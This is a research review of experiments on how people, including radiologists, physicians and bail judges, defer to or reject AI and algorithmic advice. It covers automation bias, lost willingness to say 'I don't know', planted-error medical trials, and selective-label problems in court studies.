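Overall, the chatbot did not reduce accuracy. It was right about half the time, so averaging the two accuracy figures gives about 51%, slightly more than people managed alone. Copying a source that is about as good as oneself saves effort with little loss of accuracy, and Shaw and Nave say that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person. A clearer problem is that people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100, compared with 65.3 for those without it, and getting more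 wrong answers from the chatbot did not significantly reduce their confidence.

Time pressure does not seem to be why people follow wrong advice. In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered accuracy, but people followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%).

The third experiment offered some people 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also rejected fewer right answers (7.8% compared with 12.4%). Their sensitivity to the chatbot's errors, as defined in signal detection theory, was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 in the control group. It is more likely that they worked harder on the puzzles themselves than that they became more suspicious of the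 chatbot, because general suspicion would have made them reject more right answers too. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the rewarded group was right 64.2% of the time and the control group 42.4%. The rewarded group still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they received. Because the experiment combined money and feedback, we can't tell which of them helped.

### Errors that seldom occur

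Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong half the time, but most advisory systems in use make far fewer mistakes, and people are worse at finding rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for a target in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner.

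Some deference to an AI is reasonable, since a reviewer should need stronger evidence to override a more accurate one. But a reviewer who stops searching early also collects less evidence, and so may miss even an obvious error.

How much people rely on AI advice also depends on whether they find out about its errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, nobody told people that the chatbot was often wrong, and they followed it as if its mistakes were rare. Someone who accepts a wrong answer and never learns that it was wrong may count it as another success for the machine.

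### The disappearance of "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do so when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank.

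In Experiment 1a, participants could ask the AI each question. In Experiments 1b, 2 and 3, they could choose to see answers that the researchers had recorded from the AI, and in Experiment 4 they were shown the recorded answer whether or not they wanted it. Some participants in Experiments 2 to 4 also gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and received nothing for "I don't know".

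| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

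With AI, people gave wrong answers to some questions that they knew the answer to or could have worked out. In experiment 2 without money, the share of wrong answers was 55% without AI and 89% with it. About 16 of those 34 percentage points correspond to the drop in "I don't know" answers, and the other 18 to the drop in right answers. People's average confidence was still higher with AI, at 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 without it.

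This could mean that people lost confidence in their own judgement when they saw a fluent answer, or that they never tried to remember the film. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because participants did not record an answer before seeing the AI's.

When money was at stake, participants lost nothing by declining a question, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely to be right than wrong. By that standard, participants with AI answered far too often. In experiment 2, they lost an average of about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for those without AI.

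Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people say "I don't know" more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. The results did not support the second part of the prediction. In experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payments, money raised the share of "I don't know" answers by about nine percentage points without AI and six with it, and the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. The payments also made people ask the AI less often, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, but money still doubled the share of right answers, from 7% to 14%, so people must have overridden the AI more often.

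Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants who stopped saying "I don't know" can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. More capable models, including GPT-5.5, often got most of these questions right, so someone who had no idea of the turtle's colour could reasonably expect the AI to answer correctly. It is harder to excuse participants for giving up right answers. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

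### The pull of the first answer

The participants' deference is surprising, because people usually give advice too little weight. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way from their own estimate towards an adviser's.

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers, could explain both results. People who make their own estimate before hearing from an adviser stay close to it, while people who see the AI's answer first stay close to the AI's. Anchoring would also explain why people who answered first followed the AI less in the image-classification experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed.

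The film experiments offer weak evidence of the same effect. Without money at stake, participants were right 11% of the time when they had to request the AI's answer and 7% when it appeared automatically. But these figures come from separate experiments, and some participants who had to request the answer never saw the wrong advice because they didn't ask for it.

### Following the machine against the evidence

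Skitka's stories suggest that people follow a machine because they haven't looked at the contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias and regard the failure to check as a form of negligence. Their example is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues (2017) in which medical students wrote prescriptions with software that sometimes gave wrong advice. The students made commission errors, meaning they followed the wrong advice, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

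In strong automation bias, people know of the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. The best support for it comes from a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Players looked at a partner's record and judged whether the partner would cooperate. They then received advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who had judged that the partner was very unlikely to cooperate, only 6% cooperated without advice, but 44% did so when an AI recommended it. The same recommendation had no significant effect when it was attributed to an expert. These players had already examined the evidence and reached their own conclusion, so neither a failure to look at the evidence nor anchoring on the AI's answer explains what they did.

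Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. The researchers did not control for the experts' confidence, so some of the changes for the worse may still have been reasonable decisions by experts who doubted their own judgement.

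Jovchevski and colleagues argue that whether trust is excessive depends on how good the system is, not on how confident the person feels. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The officer knows that the AI's training data contain too few such applicants, but accepts its high-risk rating because the AI has usually been right. This is a convincing case of bias because the officer has a specific reason to doubt the rating. The pathology results are weaker evidence for strong automation bias because they don't show that the experts had a comparable reason to doubt the AI.

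### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore machines that would have helped them. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with access to the chatbot got 29% of the puzzles wrong even when it had the right answer, mainly because they often didn't consult it. Once they had seen a right answer, they rarely rejected it.

People may stop relying on a machine altogether after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this reaction in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They asked people to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and let them choose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and a person in 20%, someone who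 switches from the model to the person after its first mistake will get twice as many wrong answers from then on.

Logg, Minson and Moore seem to contradict this in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people the same advice under different labels, and people changed their estimates more when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people. In a 2002 study discussed by Jovchevski and colleagues, Dzindolet and colleagues also found that most people expected an automated aid to perform much better than a human one.

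These findings are compatible because they concern different moments and different comparisons. People often start with high expectations of a machine, and an error disappoints them more if they expected the machine to be nearly perfect. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. They were also comparing it with other people, and their preference for it weakened when the alternative was their own estimate. A doctor or judge with an advisory system is usually comparing its advice with their own judgment.

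Explaining why an aid makes errors can restore people's trust in it, even when that trust is unwarranted. When Dzindolet and colleagues told people why the aid might make mistakes, they trusted it more, although they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

Seeing errors doesn't always make people reject correct advice. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received feedback rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers and accepted more of its right ones. This may be because they could check each answer by solving the puzzle. Someone forecasting a student's career can't tell in advance which of the model's forecasts will fail. After seeing an error, they can only rely on the model less in general, so they reject more of its correct forecasts too.

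## How do doctors respond to AI advice in controlled trials?

Most people in the experiments described so far were students or online volunteers with no special skill at the task. Doctors are skilled at the tasks they are tested on, and medicine has more controlled evidence than any other field on how experts use AI advice. Most of the trials use written or recorded cases with known answers, so researchers can plant errors in the advice without endangering patients.

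### Wrong advice on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each to a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps determine what care the patient needs next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

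| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the AI's advice was wrong, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). These radiologists had more than 15 years of practice on average.

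All three groups also departed from correct advice about a fifth of the time. Over the 40 mammograms, these rates imply an accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The simulated AI was right on 28 of the 40, or 70%, so only the five very experienced radiologists were more accurate than it was, by about one percentage point.

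The radiologists had the suggestions for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done on the same images alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham compared aided and unaided reading in 2026, using a real commercial AI tool. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with the tool marking suspicious areas. Of the 14 cancers the tool failed to mark, the median reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the tool.

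These were omission errors, and eye-tracking suggested that readers looked a little less carefully at these cases. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and each fixation was slightly shorter. But on the 14 healthy cases where the tool marked something, readers improved, correctly clearing 39% instead of 21%. Each mark came with a suspicion score, so a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them. On one healthy mammogram where no score was above 35%, the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

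### Planted errors in a chatbot's diagnoses

Doctors increasingly use language models to help diagnose patients from written histories, a more open-ended task than rating an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors still mislead doctors trained to look for them. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

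Three graders, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those whose recommendations included planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

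This average probably understates the harm from a wrong recommendation, because three of the six recommendations in the flawed set were sound. If both groups did equally well on those three patients, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Participants did not have to read the recommendations. About 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

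Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information would have this effect, whether or not it came from an AI. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups received recommendations from ChatGPT and the only difference was the planted errors, according to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025). The trial therefore shows that wrong advice made these doctors' diagnoses worse, but not that they trusted the advice because it came from a machine.

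To settle this, a trial would need a third group that received the same flawed text labelled as a colleague's opinion. If this group scored as badly as the group with the AI label, the objection would be right. If it scored better, the difference would measure automation bias in the strict sense. The label did matter in Klingbeil's trust game, where players followed an AI against their own judgement but not a human expert, but doctors with a patient's history in front of them may not do the same. The answer affects the remedy, because teaching doctors to be warier of AI won't help much if they trust colleagues just as readily.

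A fourth group with no advice would show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial among similarly trained physicians in Pakistan, suggests that it may not have been. Physicians without a language model scored 42.6% in that trial, while those who received planted errors in the later one scored 73.3%. But the two trials tested different physicians and may have used different cases.

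Doctors can also agree with wrong advice by coincidence, because some cases mislead both doctors and AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) controlled for this in 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them in only some. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they could not. More than two thirds of the agreement with visible wrong suggestions might therefore have occurred even if the doctors had not seen them. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

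### An AI that gets worse without warning

An AI can start to fail after months of working well, for instance because of a technical fault or a change in the patient population. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice. The 48 participants were 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. They first read that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation. Each then classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from the AI.

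The researchers had edited the recommendations so that the AI was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten, and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of the sounds in each block were normal, so random guessing would have given 50%. Afterwards, only six participants mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

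Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before or while they see advice. It did not improve accuracy overall, and in the last block these participants were less accurate (52%) than those who saw the recommendation first (65%). The accuracy of their unaided answers stayed about the same from block to block, so they must have changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's advice.

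These participants also lost confidence in their own first answers, although those answers were no worse, and this happened before they lost trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

That would be reasonable for someone who believed the figure. Suppose a doctor is right about 75% of the sounds and the AI about 96%, and they make their mistakes independently. The AI alone is right in 0.25 × 0.96 = 24% of cases and the doctor alone in 0.75 × 0.04 = 3%, so the AI is right in eight out of nine disagreements. If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 50% without the doctor knowing, it is right in only one in four. Recording an answer first makes the disagreement obvious, but it doesn't show the doctor whether the AI's accuracy has dropped, and the procedure never revealed the right answers.

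The number of disagreements would have been a better clue. The same doctor would disagree with the AI on about 30% of sounds when it is 90% accurate, and on 75% when it is always wrong. A hospital can track this rate over thousands of cases more easily than a doctor can over ten. Schlicker and colleagues also argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

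They propose two possible definitions of successful oversight: doctors with the AI must do better than the AI alone, or they must do no worse than doctors without it.

| Block | AI accuracy | Better than the AI alone? | No worse than unaided doctors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | No | Yes |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 50% | Yes | No |
| 4 | 0% | Yes | No |

No block met both standards. Block 1 has a "yes" in the last column because Schlicker and colleagues report a fall below the unaided level only for the other three. The first standard becomes easier to meet as the AI gets worse, and a single right answer is enough if the AI is always wrong. Doctors could meet the second even if they failed to use most of an excellent AI's advice. A hospital needs the first comparison to decide whether to remove the doctor from the process, and the second to decide whether to switch off the AI.

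The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Real faults may also be subtler or intermittent. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes another experiment, whose result matches what Schlicker and colleagues expected about the order of advice. Both lay people and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement.

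### Pathologists under time pressure

Some medical judgements are estimates on a scale, and advice can shift them without replacing them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analyses more fully the earlier experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells. The experts judged the same 20 images once without AI and once with it, at least two weeks apart. A real AI made the predictions, and about half of them were highly accurate. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

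The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer. The 560 cases include those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where this mistake was possible.

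By this measure, changes for the worse outnumbered the 29 changes for the better. But the AI also reduced the experts' average distance from the true share, from about 14 percentage points to 12. Both results can be true because a small shift near 25% can change the classification, while a large improvement from 90% to 70% does not. No group estimated the images twice without AI, so some of the 38 experts' changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency.

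A statistical model of the final estimates gave the expert's own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44. The countdown raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48, but experts abandoned right answers 19 times both with and without it. The wrong estimates they adopted were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and such scattered estimates, that difference could easily be chance. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each one.

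### Doctors who score below the model

Doctors can also gain almost nothing from a language model that is much better than they are at the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either GPT-4 and conventional references or the references alone. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4, now long out of date, scored 92% working alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives a confidence interval of −4 to 8 points for the benefit of access to GPT-4.

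Physicians may not have known how to use the chatbot. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined the chat logs from two randomised trials to see whether this explained their scores. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it, some wrote a summary and others typed short, search-engine-style queries. None of these approaches was associated with higher scores. Another possibility is that physicians saw good answers and rejected them, but final scores can't show whether they did. The scoring also rewarded listing the evidence for and against each diagnosis, so part of the model's lead may have come from writing more complete answers.

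Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, redesigned the interaction to make the advice harder to ignore. They instructed a customised GPT-4 to give its own diagnosis, compare it with the physician's, and comment on where the two agreed and disagreed. Of the 70 physicians, 27 used the AI from the start. The other 43 answered on their own before consulting it, and their first answers provided the score for physicians without AI.

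| Trial | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (AI second) | 87% |
| Trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above physicians with it |

The physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial closed most of the gap with the model, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Among those who answered before consulting the AI, the combined score for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw its opinion and fell in 12. The order made no significant difference to the total score, but physicians who had the AI from the start did 8.9 points better on the combined score. One reason may be that the physician's first answer influenced the AI's second opinion. The transcripts suggested this happened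 even though the AI was instructed to analyse the case separately.

Sánchez concludes that AI has not improved open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but found only one eligible randomised trial, by Goh and colleagues, and excluded preprints. Newer results are more favourable but uneven. In the simulated consultations, doctors included a correct diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of cases with the AI assistant and 62.3% without it. However, doctors in that trial could not use outside references in either condition, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians given a language model's standard answers were only 5.0 points more accurate than those without advice, and the difference was not significant.

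Doctors also seem to benefit from AI advice when they must choose a treatment and there is no single right answer. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested 92 physicians on five such cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but spent about two minutes longer on each case.

### What experience and training change

More experienced readers resisted wrong advice better in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports the same pattern among nine readers who looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 when they read the same scans alone. Very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without the AI. There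 were only three readers at each level of experience, so individual differences could explain much of this pattern.

Experience did not affect the results in Schlicker and colleagues' trial. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI, including when it was right. Experience also does not protect people from every kind of error, since experienced pilots in the cockpit research were more prone to omission errors.

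*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn from their patients where an AI goes wrong. The 105 physicians in the study, who had 13 years of experience on average, decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

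The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the right answer for both was 50. Because they followed the label, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they saw little of how such patients fared without the drug, which would have been evidence against the label. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, feedback helped people catch a chatbot's mistakes, but it told them directly whether each answer was right. The physicians could see that a treated patient had recovered, but not whether that patient would have recovered without the drug.

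The evidence on training is harder to interpret. Trained physicians in Pakistan gained 27.5 points from a language model after adjustment, while the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial gained two. Training may explain some of the difference, but the Pakistani physicians also started from a much lower score, 42.6% compared with 74%, and so had more room to improve. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the training course, so measuring its effect would require a trial that randomly assigned some doctors to training and others to none.

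Training did not prevent all errors among Qazi and colleagues' physicians. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a remedy. AI-trained physicians still scored 7.6 points higher when cues about the model's accuracy accompanied its advice.

### From planted errors to real patients

Researchers plant many errors in the AI's advice because they need enough of them to measure, and the error rate they choose partly determines whether over-reliance or under-reliance looks worse. At the rates in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, where 30% of the advice was wrong, inexperienced radiologists would make about 24 mistakes per 100 mammograms after wrong advice and 14 after right advice, so over-reliance looks worse. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would make about four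 mistakes after wrong advice and 19 after right advice, and under-reliance would look worse.

Doctors would probably respond differently if the AI were rarely wrong than they do in a trial with many planted errors, because people look less carefully for rare errors. Such a trial can therefore exaggerate the total harm from bad advice while underestimating how often doctors would accept any given piece of it.

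Many trials also remove things doctors use to catch mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues' participants could not examine the patient or see other clinical information, and the pathologists had no clinical background for their samples. On the other hand, doctors in an experiment don't have other patients waiting, and they know someone is studying their decisions. Sánchez classes the evidence that reliance on AI impairs doctors' performance as preliminary because it comes from single studies or limited designs. The evidence that AI helps detect disease on images is stronger and includes large randomised screening trials.

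One large trial of a language model has followed real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at primary care facilities in Kenya to work with or without a language model in their electronic records. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinician had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial found no sign that the model harmed patients. Because treatment rarely failed even without the model, better diagnoses could have changed this outcome for very few people.

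## What do judges, caseworkers and soldiers do with AI recommendations?

In most of the medical trials, researchers knew the right answer to every case, but they often can't find out whether a bail or child protection decision was right. The judges and child protection workers who make those decisions seldom find out either. Officials also override recommendations often, so the value of human review depends heavily on whether those overrides are good.

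### The outcome nobody sees

Court records can't show whether a judge was right to detain defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing, because nobody sees what those defendants would have done if released. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, all with the same risk score, and the judge releases 80 and detains 20. Of the 80, eight miss a court date or are arrested again. If the other 20 were like them, two would have done the same, and the judge detained 18 people unnecessarily. But the judge may have detained the 20 because of something the algorithm had no record of, such as threats against a witness, and perhaps 15 of them would have missed court or been arrested again.

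Researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, call this the selective label problem. An analysis that ignores it can be worthless. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to estimate what share of bail judges in one American city did worse than an algorithm. When they assumed the best and then the worst about every detained defendant, the estimate ranged from 0% to 98%.

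One way to avoid the problem is to choose at random which cases come with a recommendation. Here are invented results for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

| | Judge alone | Judge with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then offended | 100 | 80 |
| Released, did not offend | 600 | 570 |
| Detained | 300 | 350 |

Let M be the number of people in each group who would not offend if released. We don't know M, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge alone wrongly released 100 people and wrongly detained M − 600, which makes M − 500 mistakes. With the recommendation, the judge made 80 + (M − 570) = M − 490 mistakes. The recommendation therefore added ten mistakes, whatever M is. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The method gives the difference in mistakes between the two groups,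 but not the total in either. It can also set upper and lower limits on how well the algorithm would do alone, but can't give an exact figure.

Another solution relies on the more or less random assignment of cases to judges in many courts. If a lenient judge and a strict judge receive similar defendants, researchers can use the lenient judge's releases to see how people whom the strict judge would have detained tend to behave. They still have to extrapolate for defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains.

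### A recommendation that changed few decisions

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the first method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomised trial of risk scores in judges' decisions. After an arrest, the judge either released the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a formula converts the ratings into a recommendation.

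The interim data cover 1,891 cases. Decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge saw it and 69.9% of the time when the judge did not, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Overrides were mostly more lenient than the recommendation. In 17.1% of the cases where the judge saw the recommendation, the judge chose a signature bond against a recommendation of cash bail, and in 7.4% the reverse.

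The recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate, either overall or among white or non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it in the right cases. One judge made all these decisions, so the trial provides little evidence about how much judges differ.

Following the algorithm automatically would probably have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. But the algorithm recommended cash bail in over a third of cases, while the judge working alone set it in a quarter, so this comparison doesn't separate skill from strictness.

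### Which judges improve on the algorithm?

Angelova and colleagues separate a judge's leniency from skill at choosing whom to release by holding the release rate fixed. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers compare the misconduct that followed with their estimate of the misconduct if the algorithm had released the 80% it rated safest. Leniency alone therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and a judge does better than the algorithm only by releasing people who commit less misconduct.

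The data come from a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and early 2020. Judges there received a report with two risk scores, a recommendation, and details that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's housing and a full description of the charges. They overrode 12% of recommendations to release and over half of those to detain, for an overall rate of 18%.

Most of these overrides did harm. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been if the judges had followed the algorithm while releasing the same share of defendants. Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly seven in ten would have done at least as well by flipping a coin. The remaining tenth were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm.

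The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who were similar on the factors it used. They also had similar experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which hardly predicts misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors such as a threat to a victim. After handling a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they detained more low-risk defendants who had no connection to it. In a survey, the weaker judges ranked race and other demographic factors as more important than the better judges did, and put less emphasis on mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford to pay.

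Extra information helps only if the official can tell which parts of it matter. Earlier work by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, supports this. A model trained to imitate judges' bail decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges themselves, presumably because it copied their general policy without their lapses. The judges also released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%, and gave too much weight to the seriousness of the current charge.

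The description of good judges is less certain than the finding that most judges do badly, because the top tenth is only about six people in a sample that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put at 62 judges. The comparison also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct. That is a fair assumption for bail in this city, where the law permits no other aim, and the results held up when Angelova and colleagues looked separately at different kinds of misconduct and groups of defendants.

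### Someone to share the blame

A recommendation can also change what judges do without giving them new information. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could already hear over the phone whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high, and the method of calculating risk stayed the same. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this change in the law to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction.

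Before the law, judges set no money bail for about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. With the new recommendation, this share rose by about 15 percentage points, so judges still overrode it in roughly half of cases. To override it, they only had to give a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so part of the rise may have come from judges who had not previously asked for it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30–40% more common among defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low-risk.

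Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake becomes visible only after a lenient decision. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge gets the blame, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. This selection problem, which also frustrates researchers, gives judges a reason to be strict. An official recommendation to release shifts some of the blame to the legislature. The data fit this explanation, but they would also fit a simpler one, that some judges treated a recommendation written into law as an instruction.

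Evidence from elections gives some further support to the idea that judges use recommendations as protection. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behaviour shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the algorithm more often did not make their decisions noticeably better.

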